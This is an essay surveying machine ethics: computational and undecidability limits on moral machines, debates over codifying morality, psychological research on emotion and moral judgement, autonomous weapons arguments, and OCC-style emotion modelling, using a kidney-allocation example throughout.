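No learner can predict new cases better than chance without making assumptions. Suppose a program predicts whether each of three days will be sunny or rainy, which gives eight possible weather histories. Whatever method the program uses, it gets every day right in one history and every day wrong in another. If all eight are equally likely, it is wrong half the time on average. It can do better only if the weather follows a pattern that the program's assumptions fit.

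With suitable assumptions, learning can be surprisingly cheap. Suppose the machine has a finite set of candidate rules and one of them is correct. A standard result gives a number of examples that is enough:

n = (1/ε) × ln(|H|/δ)

Here |H| is the number of candidate rules, ε is the share of new cases the machine may get wrong, and δ is the chance we accept that it will get more than that share wrong. For a million candidates, a 5% error rate and a 1% chance of failure, n = 20 × ln(100,000,000), or about 369 examples. For a trillion candidates, n is only about 645.

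The formula doesn't provide a way to find a rule that fits the examples, and for some kinds of rule that search is NP-hard. The new cases also have to come from the same source as the examples, so 369 verdicts about firefighters may not help a machine judge whistleblowers. And the designer has to choose the candidate rules and trust the labels, which means making moral assumptions before learning starts. Stenseke thinks justifying those assumptions is a bigger problem than the computation. He also stresses that large neural networks learn much better in practice than the theory suggests, and that researchers can't rigorously explain why. So of all his results, those about learning are probably the least reliable guide to what machines will be able to do.

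### Perfect machines and adequate ones

Stenseke concludes from this that "perfect moral machines are impossible". A perfect machine would find the best answer to every problem its moral theory sets, within the time available. His conclusion seems right, though some of it depends on the unproved belief that NP-hard problems can't be solved efficiently, but the standard is extremely high. The conclusion doesn't rule out a machine that allocates one kidney between two patients, since a problem that small is easy to compute even if the general version is intractable.

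Stenseke wants designers to aim for the best result that limited time, memory and knowledge allow, so they have to decide how far from the ideal is acceptable. Some approximation methods guarantee how close they will get to the best possible result, but that guarantee may be weak. A method that always achieves at least half the best possible result could save 50 people when a better plan would have saved 100. Whether that is good enough is a moral question, and the answer might depend on how long the better plan would have taken to find.

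He also proposes that moral theories should respect these limits, so a theory that requires calculations nobody could complete should be revised, at least as a guide to action. A defender could answer that a standard nobody can meet may still be correct.

### The halting-problem arguments

Some authors have tried to show that computers face a barrier in ethics that more time and memory can't remove. They rely on Turing's proof that no program can always tell whether any given program would stop on a given input. If such a program, H, existed, we could write a program D that reads another program's code and uses H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own code as input. D would then run forever if H's answer is "it stops", and stop if the answer is "it runs forever". When D is given its own code, either answer from H is wrong, so H can't exist.

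Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, turn this into a trolley problem. An engineer with a criminal past, who seems to have reformed, delivers software to control a railway switch. She hands over all the source code. A robot guard has to decide whether to release her or keep her in custody. The argument runs as follows:

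1. If the software would never send a train onto a track where people are working, the guard should release her. If it would do so on any input, the guard should hold her.
2. The guard has the full code and the software is deterministic, so the available information settles which choice is right.
3. The guard chooses by running a program.
4. No program can tell, for every piece of software, whether it would ever carry out a particular instruction.
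5. Therefore no robot guard can make the right choice in every such case.

The fourth premise follows from Turing's result. For any program B, an engineer can write switch software that works normally but also runs one more step of B each time it receives a signal. If B ever stops, the software sends the next train into the workers, so the software is safe only if B runs forever. A guard that could always tell safe software from dangerous software could therefore solve the halting problem. It doesn't help if the engineer promises that her software is fast, because one extra step per signal takes very little time.

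The argument is valid, and it doesn't depend on the usual excuses for a wrong judgment, such as missing information or a dilemma with no right answer. But its conclusion is about the guard's performance across all possible software, so the guard could still be right about this engineer. Englert and colleagues acknowledge that programs can settle many individual cases.

Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, aims at a stronger conclusion about machines that learn explicit moral principles from the bottom up:

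1. A full moral agent must be able to reach a new decision in every situation and in time. Letting events continue according to an earlier decision, because it failed to make a new one, doesn't count as acting morally.
2. The machines in question work by running programs.
3. Because of the halting problem, no "Moral Checking Machine" could establish with certainty that such machines will always reach a decision.
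4. Therefore these machines are not full moral agents.

The last step is doubtful because a machine might always decide even if nobody can prove that it will. The third premise also needs care. Turing showed that no single checker works for every program, but we can often prove that a particular program stops. For example, a designer could have the machine compare options for ten seconds and then choose the best one it has found. This machine always decides, and its choice uses new information, so it isn't just continuing with an earlier plan. It may decide badly, but that is a different objection. Passamonti accepts that machines can compute some moral decisions.

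### Do these limits count against real machines?

An obvious reply is that people have the same limits. Passamonti claims that a human operator of the drone in his example would always reach a decision, but he gives no argument for this, and people sometimes freeze. Englert and colleagues deliberately make no claim about whether a human guard would do better. If a computer could in principle simulate the guard's brain, Turing's result applies to the guard as well. If it couldn't, we would still need some reason to think that people can solve problems that no program can. People's reasoning in strategic games is also quite shallow, at about 1.5 levels deep on average, according to an analysis by Camerer and colleagues that Stenseke cites.

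So the limits don't give people an advantage over machines. They don't show that machines are safe to use either, since thousands of copies of one program can make the same mistake.

Another reply is that the worst cases are rare. Real cases often have a structure that a good program can exploit. In kidney exchange, for example, many patients have a willing donor whose kidney doesn't suit them, and hospitals can arrange swaps in which each donor gives to somebody else's patient. Finding the best set of swaps is NP-hard if the hospitals limit how many pairs can take part in one swap to, say, three. Abraham, Blum and Sandholm proved this in 2007, and in the same work presented a program that found the best solution for 10,000 simulated pairs.

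This reply is weaker when someone deliberately chooses hard cases. Most switch software would be easy to classify, but a clever saboteur would write a program that is hard to classify. If a moral machine handles insurance claims or military targets, people will also look for inputs it gets wrong.

Designers can also restrict the machine to cases it can settle. The guard could release the engineer only after proving her software safe. It would then never release a saboteur, but it would hold some innocent engineers forever, so the designer has to choose which mistake is worse. Restricting the software is a better option. Undecidability depends on unlimited memory, which no real device has. A controller with 40 bits of memory has 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) possible states, and a computer that checks a billion states a second could go through them all in 18 minutes. The memory has to be small,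 though, because with 80 bits the same check would take 38 million years.

The railway could instead leave the software unchecked and install an interlock, a simple device that blocks any command to send a train onto a closed track. It then matters much less that the guard cannot work out everything the software might ever do, because the interlock checks only one command at a time. This seems the most useful answer to Englert and colleagues' case, though it works only where a simple device can recognise the forbidden outcome.

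### Can anyone write morality down?

The guard's principle fits in one sentence, yet no program can always apply it. Some philosophers think nobody can write down much of morality, even though good judges can apply it. Morality is codifiable if somebody could state it in full as a finite set of general principles. John McDowell argued in *Virtue and Reason* (1979) that it isn't. He thought that however carefully you wrote out a virtuous person's principles, there would be cases in which applying them mechanically struck her as wrong, even if she hadn't changed her mind.

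McDowell argues that a person can judge consistently without being guided by a formula, even one she can't state. He uses an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which a pupil learning to add 2 correctly writes 996, 998, 1000, but then continues 1004, 1008 and sincerely believes he is going on in the same way. We could give him another rule to explain the first, but he could misunderstand that one too. At some point, going on correctly depends on sharing other people's sense of what counts as the same. This weakens the case for inferring a hidden moral formula from consistent judgments, but it doesn't show that there isn't one, because "add 2" has a formula even though the pupil misunderstands it.

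Jonathan Dancy's argument in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) and earlier work is more directly about how reasons combine. Dancy is a particularist, so he thinks moral judgement doesn't depend on general principles. He argues that a feature that counts in favour of one action can count against another, or not count at all. If I have borrowed a book from you, that is normally a reason to return it. But if I discover that you stole it from the library, Dancy thinks I have no reason at all to return it to you. Somebody's pleasure usually makes an action better, but a torturer's pleasure seems to make the torture worse.

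This is a problem for any moral calculus that gives pleasure or fear one fixed weight. The designer can add a separate weight for pleasure in cruelty, and then for other combinations, but covering every combination of 30 morally relevant features would take 2³⁰ − 1 weights, about a billion, as before.

Defenders of principles reply that most combinations won't need their own weight. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, in *Principled Ethics* (2006), point out that a principle can include its exceptions, as in "pleasure counts in favour of an action unless it is pleasure in someone's suffering". Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that right actions must share some pattern, because otherwise nobody could learn the word "right" from a limited number of examples and apply it to new ones. These are good objections to the idea that morality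 has no pattern, but the pattern may still be too complex for anyone to state.

Machine learning makes that possibility more plausible. A neural network can learn to recognise faces from examples, although nobody can write down principles that work as well. A network might learn moral judgement in the same way and store the pattern in billions of numbers. Its verdicts would be computable because those numbers are a finite description, but the numbers wouldn't be principles that a person could read and follow. Morality could therefore be computable without being codifiable, in which case McDowell's argument wouldn't rule out a moral machine. To show that a network had learned moral judgement, researchers would have to test whether it responds to moral reasons or to superficial features of its examples.

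Nobody can check such a pattern the way they can check a principle. You can read "never lie to a patient", think of a patient whose abusive husband is listening, and see at once what the principle implies. Passamonti makes a related complaint that we can't inspect the morals a machine has learned. We can only test it on cases. If a network gives the right verdict in all 3,000 randomly chosen cases, we can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 0.1%, but only for cases from the same source. The test covers unusual cases badly, which are where we most need to know what the machine will do.

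People's judgement isn't transparent either. We trust experienced doctors partly because of their record, and they can't always state the principles behind their decisions. A written principle is harder to check than it looks if it contains a word such as "cruel", because two people can agree with it and apply it differently. A designer can still put simple checks around a learned system, such as blocking any prescription for a drug on the patient's list of allergies. That works like the railway interlock, because a program can look up the list. A program can't use a list or sensor to establish that an act is cruel, so a check for cruelty would need the same kind of judgement as the machine it was checking.

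## Leaving emotion out

Most people rely partly on feeling to recognise cruelty, so if a machine needs judgement to recognise it, the machine may need feeling too. Many researchers nevertheless think a machine would decide better without emotions. They nearly always mean the decision-maker's own emotions, so their arguments don't justify ignoring the fear of a patient affected by the decision.

### The case for an unemotional judge

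Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, who built W.D. and MedEthEx, think it is better to follow a good principle consistently than to be at the mercy of one's emotions. People often know what they ought to do but lose their temper or make an exception for a friend. MedEthEx gives the same advice for the same ratings, no matter how long the shift has been. The Andersons don't claim that such a machine is a full moral agent. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, a joint paper with Poulsen, Byford and colleagues (2019), they call this limit "a good feature", because they don't want machines to be capable of acting unethically and want the blame to fall on the people who design and build them.

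Ronald Arkin applies the argument to war. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is sure of its target, and it won't shoot a prisoner out of revenge. According to *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems*, Arkin bases his view of human soldiers mainly on an Iraq War study, for which the US Army Surgeon General's office surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in 2006. About 10% admitted mistreating civilians by unnecessarily hitting them or damaging their property. Fewer than half agreed that they should treat all civilians with dignity and respect. Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely as others to admit mistreating civilians.

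These figures set a low standard for robots, but they don't show that a robot would beat it. The link with anger is only a correlation, and the angriest soldiers may have been through the worst fighting. The survey also didn't count the times pity stopped somebody from firing. *Crimes of Dispassion* argues from the history of systematic killing that calm violence has dangers of its own. It draws on the philosopher Günther Anders, who feared that people could become parts of a machine and contribute to results they would reject if they could imagine them.

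Roderick Firth's *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952) proposes that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact, imagines all of them vividly, and is impartial, consistent and "dispassionate", by which Firth meant free of emotions such as jealousy, personal hatred and love for particular people. But the observer still reacts to what it imagines, and that reaction determines what is right. A machine with no feelings would be dispassionate in Firth's sense, but it might have no such reaction, so his theory supports unfeeling machines less than the word "dispassionate" suggests.

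The psychologist Paul Bloom objects specifically to empathy, by which he means feeling what you think somebody else feels. In *Against Empathy* (2016), he argues that it favours people who are nearby, attractive or similar to us, and one person over many. He discusses a 1995 experiment by Daniel Batson and colleagues, in which participants heard about Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness who was waiting for treatment. They could move her up the list ahead of children who needed it more or had waited longer. Of the participants told to stay objective, 33% moved her up, compared with 73% of those told to imagine how she felt. Empathy could bias the decision in the kidney case too, because patient B's fear is vivid and nobody has described how patient A feels.

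Bloom recommends combining reasoning about costs and benefits with compassion, which is concern for people's welfare without sharing their feelings. Another experiment shows why the concern is needed. In *Sympathy and Callousness*, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic (2007) asked people for donations to fight hunger in Africa. People gave about twice as much when they read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, as when they read statistics about millions. When people first did some arithmetic to make them think more coolly, the gap narrowed only because they gave less to Rokia, not because they gave more to the millions.

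People may need feelings to motivate them to act on what they know. A machine acts on whatever objective its designer gives it, so it might do without feelings. Loyalty, guilt and forgiveness help people live together under shared norms, but the philosopher Peter Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, suggests that an agent could live under norms without them. It would need to regulate its own behaviour, represent what others want and know, and make and keep agreements. He points out that corporations and governments have no unified consciousness and no feelings, yet they sign contracts and can hold themselves to rules.

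Corporations are an imperfect example, because the people inside them have feelings, and Railton admits that we are still working out how to keep corporations in check. His other comparison is with translation. A program could translate François Villon's line "Où sont les neiges d'antan?" as "Where are the snows of yesteryear?" without feeling nostalgia, if it had learned enough about language to avoid "the snows of previous years". In the same way, Railton thinks, a machine could model somebody's distress from their behaviour and give weight to what they want, without feeling that distress. It would still have to learn what nostalgia or distress means to people, and learn it from those who feel them.

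### Brain scans and brain damage

If people need emotion to make good moral judgments, a designer who leaves it out may leave out something the machine needs. Psychologists and neuroscientists have studied what emotion contributes, and several of their best-known results look weaker now than when they first appeared.

In *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, Joshua Greene and colleagues (2001) ran two experiments, with nine participants each, in which they scanned people's brains while they answered 60 dilemmas. Some dilemmas were "personal", such as pushing the large man off the bridge, and some were "impersonal", such as switching the train to the branch line. Others had nothing to do with morality, such as whether to take a bus or a train. In personal dilemmas, areas that earlier studies had linked to emotion were more active than in the other two kinds, and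 areas linked to working memory were less active. People who approved of a personal harm also took longer to answer than people who rejected it. Greene and colleagues suggested that the thought of pushing somebody provokes a strong emotional reaction, which anyone who approves of the push has to overcome.

Nine people is a very small sample, and the brain areas in question do other jobs as well, so activity in them doesn't directly measure emotion. Jonathan McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the response times in 2009 and found that the difference came from a few scenarios that almost everybody quickly rejected, such as murdering an unpleasant boss. The difference disappeared without those scenarios, so the response times no longer support Greene's theory. Greene accepted this, but argued that other experiments still supported it. In 2019, Bence Bago and Wim De Neys asked people for an instant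 answer under time pressure, followed by a considered one. Most of those whose considered answer was to save the greater number had already given that answer instantly, so they hadn't needed slow reasoning to overcome an emotional reaction.

People's answers to the dilemmas have replicated much better. Bago and a large international team tested 27,502 people in 45 countries. They reported in 2022 that people in every group of cultures were less willing to sacrifice somebody when doing so took physical force. Researchers disagree about why physical force makes this difference.

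Brain damage gives more direct evidence, because researchers can see what changes when part of the brain stops working. In *Damage to the Prefrontal Cortex Increases Utilitarian Moral Judgements*, Michael Koenigs, Liane Young and colleagues (2007) studied six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the bottom centre of the front of the brain. Such patients usually keep their general intelligence but show much less guilt, embarrassment and empathy. The researchers compared the six patients' responses to 50 scenarios with those of 12 patients who had damage elsewhere in the brain and 12 people with no brain damage.

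The three groups answered similarly on non-moral and impersonal scenarios. The six patients approved of harm more often than either comparison group in 13 difficult personal scenarios, such as smothering a crying baby so that enemy soldiers don't find and kill a group of people in hiding. In eight easier personal scenarios, such as a mother killing a newborn she doesn't want, the patients rejected the harm as firmly as the other groups.

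Koenigs and colleagues read this as evidence that emotion is necessary for the usual response to one kind of dilemma. In a separate 2007 study, Koenigs and Daniel Tranel had patients with the same kind of damage play a game in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. The patients refused unfair offers more often than other people did, which looks more like anger than calm calculation. This makes it harder to argue that the patients simply saw the dilemmas more clearly, as someone who thinks we ought to save the greater number might. Guy Kahane and Nicholas Shackel also objected in 2008 that many of the scenarios in the dilemma study didn't set the greatest total benefit against a moral rule, so approving of the harm didn't always amount to utilitarian reasoning.

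A more worrying result came in 2010, when Young and colleagues found that patients with this damage were more lenient than other people towards failed attempts to harm, including attempted murder. Suppose a woman gives a friend what she believes is poison, but it turns out to be sugar. Most people condemn her almost as strongly as if the friend had died. The patients knew what she intended but gave it less weight, and few moral theories imply that this is an improvement.

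Damage to the prefrontal cortex may do more harm in early childhood than in adulthood. In 1999, Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults whose injuries occurred before they were 16 months old. Unlike most people injured as adults, both reasoned about moral problems at a level typical of young children. Perhaps people need emotions to learn morality and can partly manage without them afterwards. Two cases are too few to establish that, but the idea matters for machines that learn from examples, because they learn mainly from people whose emotional development was normal.

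All these studies are about human brains, so they don't show that a machine needs emotion to reason morally. But a designer can learn from the patients what emotion does for people, and so what a machine without it would have to do in some other way. For example, emotion seems to help people give enough weight to a bad intention when no harm results.

### Psychopathy and disgust

People with psychopathy feel little guilt or sympathy, so they seem to be the closest human equivalent of an unfeeling judge. In *A Cognitive Developmental Approach to Morality*, James Blair (1995) tested whether they can tell moral rules from conventional ones. Most children can do this by about age four. They say that a teacher's permission would make it fine to talk in class but not to hit another child. Blair compared ten psychopathic offenders with ten other offenders and found that only the non-psychopaths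 drew the distinction.

Strangely, though, the psychopaths mistakenly treated the conventional rules as if nobody could ever relax them, rather than treating hitting as a mere convention. Blair suggested that they wanted to show they had reformed. If so, the test may have measured how they were presenting themselves.

In 2012, Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl gave 109 prisoners a test that made this strategy useless. They told the prisoners how many of the listed acts belonged in each category, so nobody could score well by calling everything seriously wrong. The prisoners' overall psychopathy scores didn't predict how well they did. A 2018 meta-analysis by Julia Marshall and colleagues covered several kinds of moral judgement and found only small correlations with psychopathy, between 0.1 and 0.2. The claim that psychopaths can't tell right from wrong is therefore much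 weaker than it was in 1995.

Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser offered another explanation in the title of a 2010 study, *Psychopaths Know Right from Wrong but Don't Care*. If they are right, feelings matter more for acting morally than for judging. But psychopaths differ from other people in more than their feelings. Railton cites research showing that they also have serious problems with attention, impulse control and foreseeing bad outcomes, even for themselves. Any of these problems might explain their behaviour, and a machine needn't share them.

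Another group of experiments seemed to show that a passing emotion can change a moral verdict. Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt (2005) hypnotised people to feel disgust when they read an ordinary word, and they judged wrongdoing more harshly when the story describing it contained that word. Other researchers used foul smells, dirty desks and bitter drinks to induce disgust. If such things affect a judge's verdicts, that is a strong reason to prefer a machine.

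In *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (2015), Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined 50 published and unpublished studies and found that disgust made judgements harsher by an average of 0.11 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen disgusted person judges more harshly than a randomly chosen comparison person about 53% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. When Landy and Goodwin corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the estimate fell to −0.01. Simone Schnall, Haidt and colleagues replied that disgust affects some people more than others, especially those who pay close attention to their own bodies, so an average can hide a real effect.

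Tastes and smells had produced the largest effects in the meta-analysis. In 2020, Eric Ghelfi and colleagues published a replication of an experiment with 57 students in which a bitter drink had made moral judgments more severe. They used 11 samples with 1,137 participants in total and didn't find the effect.

The disgust results used to be popular with people who think that emotion drives moral judgement, and their decline weakens that view. It also weakens the case for an unemotional machine, because there is less to gain from replacing a judge if an irrelevant bad smell hardly affects her. Neither point applies to feelings about the case itself. Anger at a cruel act is a response to something relevant, and none of these experiments tested whether that anger helps a person judge the act.

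### Are unfeeling robots like psychopaths?

In 2010 the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh argued that if morality depends on emotion, a robot that only follows rules is "psychopathic". It doesn't care about anybody, and its rules will sometimes conflict or fail to fit the case. He thought this would be especially dangerous in military robots.

Coeckelbergh suggests that robots might learn to produce the appearance of emotion and of full moral agency without having real feelings. He calls such robots "quasi-moral". He doubts that current robots can have feelings, or that we could ever check. But we can't check other people's feelings either, and we treat people as moral because of how they appear to us in what they say and do. Coeckelbergh (2009) had already argued that an artificial agent's performance is what counts morally.

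Psychopaths are an awkward example for this proposal, because some of them fake remorse well enough that their victims trust them. If a lack of feeling makes an agent dangerous, a sad face won't make it safer, and may make the danger harder to spot. Coeckelbergh could answer that a performance covers everything an agent does over the years, even when it thinks nobody is watching. That is a better test, but a robot that passed it would deserve trust for its behaviour, whether or not it looked sad. The appearance of emotion is easier to justify in care, where a concerned tone of voice might comfort a patient. Even there, people may come to believe that the machine shares their sadness, a risk Allen saw in Kismet.

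The comparison also leaves out motive. Psychopaths are dangerous because they have desires of their own, perhaps for money or status, and little sympathy to restrain them. A program that ranks patients for a kidney has nothing to gain from the ranking. It could still do great harm, but the cause would be an objective that omitted something important.

Carissa Véliz makes a deeper objection, which applies to well-behaved machines too. In philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary being that acts exactly like a person but feels nothing. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, asks whether such a being could be a moral agent. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

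1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons and answer for what it does.
2. To act for a moral reason, an agent must care about something and not merely follow an instruction.
3. A being that can't feel pleasure or pain can't care about anything.
4. Algorithms can't feel pleasure or pain.
5. Therefore algorithms aren't moral agents.

A robot might see somebody struggling with heavy shopping and offer to carry it. Véliz says the person's aching arms aren't a reason for the robot, because it has no desire to relieve them and no idea what an aching arm is like. For a machine like this, she writes, values can only be "items on a list", perhaps each with a numerical weight. This describes Sweeney's calculator almost exactly. Véliz doesn't require people to have felt every kind of pain. Someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour, but only because they know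 what some pain is like.

Véliz also expects machines without feelings to make worse decisions. A programmer who wants a machine to avoid causing suffering might tell it not to make people cry. The machine would then refuse to vaccinate children. The programmer could add an exception for vaccines, but the machine would still be avoiding crying rather than suffering, and would go wrong in the next case nobody had thought of. Researchers can test this prediction much more easily than the claim that a machine can't really care about anything.

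In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Jen Semler (2025) replies to the third premise by separating cognitive empathy, working out what somebody is feeling, from affective empathy, feeling it too. A machine with only cognitive empathy could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. It wouldn't know how pain feels, but Semler thinks it would know enough to recognise and meet its obligations. It could also want other people's lives to go well, because on most theories a desire is defined by what it does and needn't come with a feeling.

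She uses octopuses to show how little our own experience may contribute to moral understanding. We can't imagine what suffering is like for an octopus, yet we can understand why it would be wrong to make one suffer. Similarly, people who have known only ordinary sadness shouldn't assume they know what severe depression is like. They learn how serious it is from what depressed people tell them and from what it does to those people's lives, and a machine could learn from the same sources.

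Véliz could reasonably answer that we care about the octopus because we know what pain is and suppose that it feels something similar. Without any experience of pain, we might treat "octopuses can suffer" as just another fact, like "octopuses have three hearts". Semler's examples involve people who have felt something, and she admits that no existing being has moral understanding without any consciousness, so her claim is partly speculative. She thinks supporters of Véliz's view still have to explain why knowing that pain is bad isn't enough, and neither she nor Véliz has settled the matter.

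A designer may not need to settle this dispute, because much of it is about who counts as an agent. Véliz worries that companies will blame their algorithms when people get hurt. She wants the people who designed, commissioned and supervised a system to answer for it, since there is no point in punishing something that can't mind being punished. The Andersons are far more hopeful about ethical machines, but they agree that the blame belongs with those people. Someone can hold the hospital responsible for its kidney program without deciding whether the program could ever understand pain.

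### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser think it matters why a decision-maker acts, even if its decisions are perfect. Their 2015 argument concerns autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person approving each attack. One of their objections to these weapons relies on McDowell's claim that morality can't be written down as a set of rules. The legal philosopher John Danaher answers in *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) that a machine might instead learn from examples or copy the workings of a human brain.

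The other objection would apply even to a weapon whose judgements were as good as a person's. A soldier might join the army because he hates an ethnic group and wants to kill its members, yet obey every order and attack only legitimate targets. His conduct would be the same as a good soldier's, but many people would still think it wrong to send him. Purves and colleagues say something similar about a sociopathic soldier, who kills the right people but is unmoved by the reasons that justify it. They think an autonomous weapon resembles the sociopath because it can't act for moral reasons at all, so there is something wrong with letting it decide whom to kill, even if it chooses well.

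They allow that other considerations can outweigh this objection. Danaher's discussion shows how easily that might happen. Suppose a human soldier with sound moral judgement attacks the wrong target 20% of the time because he is slow and misreads what he sees, while a machine that can't act for moral reasons does so 5% of the time. Over 100 attacks, the machine would make 15 fewer mistakes. It would be hard to justify the soldier's 15 extra mistakes to the victims' families on the grounds that he acted for the right reasons.

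The hateful soldier is also a poor model for a machine, because he acts for a terrible reason and the machine has no reasons of its own. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* argues from this that a weapon that can't act for the wrong reason may be preferable to ordinary troops, who sometimes do. Part of our unease about the soldier also probably comes from expecting him to break the rules one day, even though in the example he never does. The sociopath is more like the machine, but it is less obvious that sending him is wrong if he behaves perfectly.

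Ordinary landmines have no reasons either, but the objection doesn't apply to them because they don't choose whom to kill. It does apply to a landmine that could spare civilians. Purves and colleagues accept this, and say that the lives saved could still make such a landmine the better weapon. Their position is consistent, but it also makes the objection look rather weak, because the objection counts against the feature that would save people.

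Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, argues that the objection is unsound. Purves and Jenkins have themselves tried a different approach in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, written with Skerker. The three concede that critics have found it difficult to explain why being killed by a machine should be morally worse than being killed by a person. They suggest that soldiers give up their right not to be attacked only to other human beings, who can understand the value of a life. On this view, a machine wrongs the people it targets because they never agreed to be its targets. The argument depends on a special relationship between soldiers, so it doesn't transfer easily to a hospital, where no patient has agreed to be a target.

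### Counting feelings as zero

A designer who accepts every argument for an unemotional judge could still make a serious mistake by ignoring the emotions of the people the decision affects. Firth's observer imagines everybody's experiences vividly, and Bloom wants concern for people's welfare, so both would count a patient's terror. But terror is hard to measure, so a designer who has already decided that the machine should be unemotional may leave it out.

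In the kidney case, where patient A leads by 6 years, leaving out B's fear gives it a value of 0, which is as definite a claim about what fear is worth as a value of 4 or 8.

This zero is also biased. Suppose a frightened patient's fear should count for 3 years, and the other patient's lead is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20 years. A machine that ignores fear makes the wrong choice whenever the lead is under 3 years, which is 15% of the time, and every mistake goes against the frightened patient. If the machine instead used a rough estimate, equally likely to be anything from 1 to 5 years, it would be wrong only 5% of the time, and its mistakes would sometimes favour one patient and sometimes the other. But a bad enough estimate is worse than none. If the machine's estimates ranged evenly from 0 to 20 years, it would be wrong about 37% of the time.

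For 130 years, English law counted grief as zero when calculating damages for a fatal accident. An Act of 1846 allowed families to claim these damages, but in *Blake v Midland Railway* (1852) the court decided that a jury could compensate a widow only for the money she had lost, not for her grief. The death of a young child, who earned nothing, could therefore cost a railway company very little. Parliament changed this in 1982 by adding a fixed sum of £3,500 for bereavement. Only a husband or wife, or the parents of an unmarried child, could claim it. The sum was crude, because grief varies and £3,500 doesn't measure it, but including it meant that grief was part of the calculation and people could argue that the amount was too low.

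Humiliation is even easier to miss because it often leaves no record. Suppose a benefits office can interview people about their debts and illnesses at an open counter, or in a private room for an extra £4 each. A program that counts only money and waiting times will choose the counter and report a saving of £4,000 for every thousand people. If avoiding the embarrassment is worth more than £4 to the average person, the office has made things worse, but the program's figures won't show it.

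Zero is sometimes the right weight for an emotion. A bigot may be truly distressed when a family of another race moves in next door, but few people would want a housing program to take his distress into account. Harsanyi excluded preferences based on sadism, envy and malice from his weighted sum. A hospital might also decide that fear shouldn't affect who gets a kidney, because patients who hide their fear would lose out to patients who show it. Others can dispute these reasons. Doctors and patients can see and object to a weight of 0 for fear if the designer lists it, but they may never notice that anybody made a choice if fear is left off the list.

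## Modelling emotion with rules and sensors

A designer who wants to give patient B's fear any weight needs an estimate of it. The estimate can come from rules about which events cause which emotions or from sensors that record her face, voice and body.

Researchers also build internal states that serve some of the functions of emotion in a machine. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Emotion*, distinguish this from recognising other people's emotions, and add that it doesn't imply the machine feels anything. In one of their examples, a humanoid robot called iCub moves less, and more cautiously, as its battery runs down. This behaviour does roughly what anxiety does for a person, though nobody programmed a state called "anxiety". (Some language models also have internal patterns for emotion concepts, called emotion vectors, that nobody programmed.) The robot's caution depends on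 its own battery level and gives it no information about how a patient feels.

### From an event to an emotion

The best-known rules come from *The Cognitive Structure of Emotions* (1988) by Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins. Their theory, called OCC, is the basis of many appraisal models, which are programs that derive an emotion from how an event relates to a person's goals, standards and tastes. Ortony and colleagues wanted computers to reason about emotions, not to have them. Developers have since made OCC the standard model for giving emotions to robots and screen characters, according to *The Relationship Between Emotion Models and Artificial Intelligence* (2017).

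The program needs to know what the person wants to happen (her goals), how she thinks people should behave (her standards) and what she likes and dislikes (her tastes). It can then classify a situation in up to three ways:

- as an event, which is desirable or undesirable given her goals
- as somebody's action, which is praiseworthy or blameworthy by her standards
- as an object, which is appealing or unappealing to her tastes

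Further distinctions narrow the result down to one or more of 22 types of emotion. For an event, it matters whether the consequences fall on her or on somebody else, and whether she was hoping for it or dreading it. Suppose a doctor tells patient B that the kidney went to patient A:

| What B believes or wants | Emotion in the model |
|---|---|
| The news is bad for her goal of staying alive | Distress |
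| She had hoped to get the kidney | Disappointment |
| She had feared that she wouldn't get it | "Fears-confirmed" |
| The news is good for A, and she is glad about that | "Happy-for" |
| The news is good for A, and she minds that | Resentment |
| The hospital treated her unfairly | Reproach, which combines with distress to make anger |

B can have several of these emotions at once. Her anger depends on whether she thinks the decision was unfair, so a good explanation might remove it even though she still has no kidney. A machine that modelled only outcomes would not account for this change in her anger.

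The program must also set each emotion's intensity. *Start Your EM(otion En)gine* (2023), a paper about video game characters, explains that intensity always depends on desirability, praiseworthiness or appeal, and that other variables adjust it. For disappointment, these include how likely the person thought the good outcome was and how much effort she had put in. Each variable has a value and a weight. The program combines them, and if the result is below a threshold, the person has no emotion of that type.

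*EEGS* (2020), which describes a program based on OCC, points out that OCC gives no explicit formulas for calculating the appraisal variables from a person's goals and standards. The designer has to choose these formulas and decide how to combine the variables. Suppose B wanted the kidney as much as possible, 10 out of 10, but thought she had only a 10% chance of getting it, or 1 out of 10. Two designers could both follow OCC, yet one might average the two numbers and get 5.5, while the other might multiply 10 by 0.1 and get 1. With a threshold of 2, the first program would give B a disappointment intensity of 3.5, and the second would give her none.

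Language models make it easier to supply the inputs, because they can work from an ordinary description of what happened. *Fine-grained Affective Processing Capabilities Emerging from Large Language Models* (2023) reports a test in which a model received simplified OCC rules and 12 short situations, and had to predict the emotion in each. It got ten right but missed disappointment and fears-confirmed, both of which B might well feel. A current model would probably do better, and we can't learn much about the old one from 12 situations. But a better model still couldn't account for B's young child unless somebody mentioned the child, and somebody would still have to convert an intensity of 3.5 into years of life.

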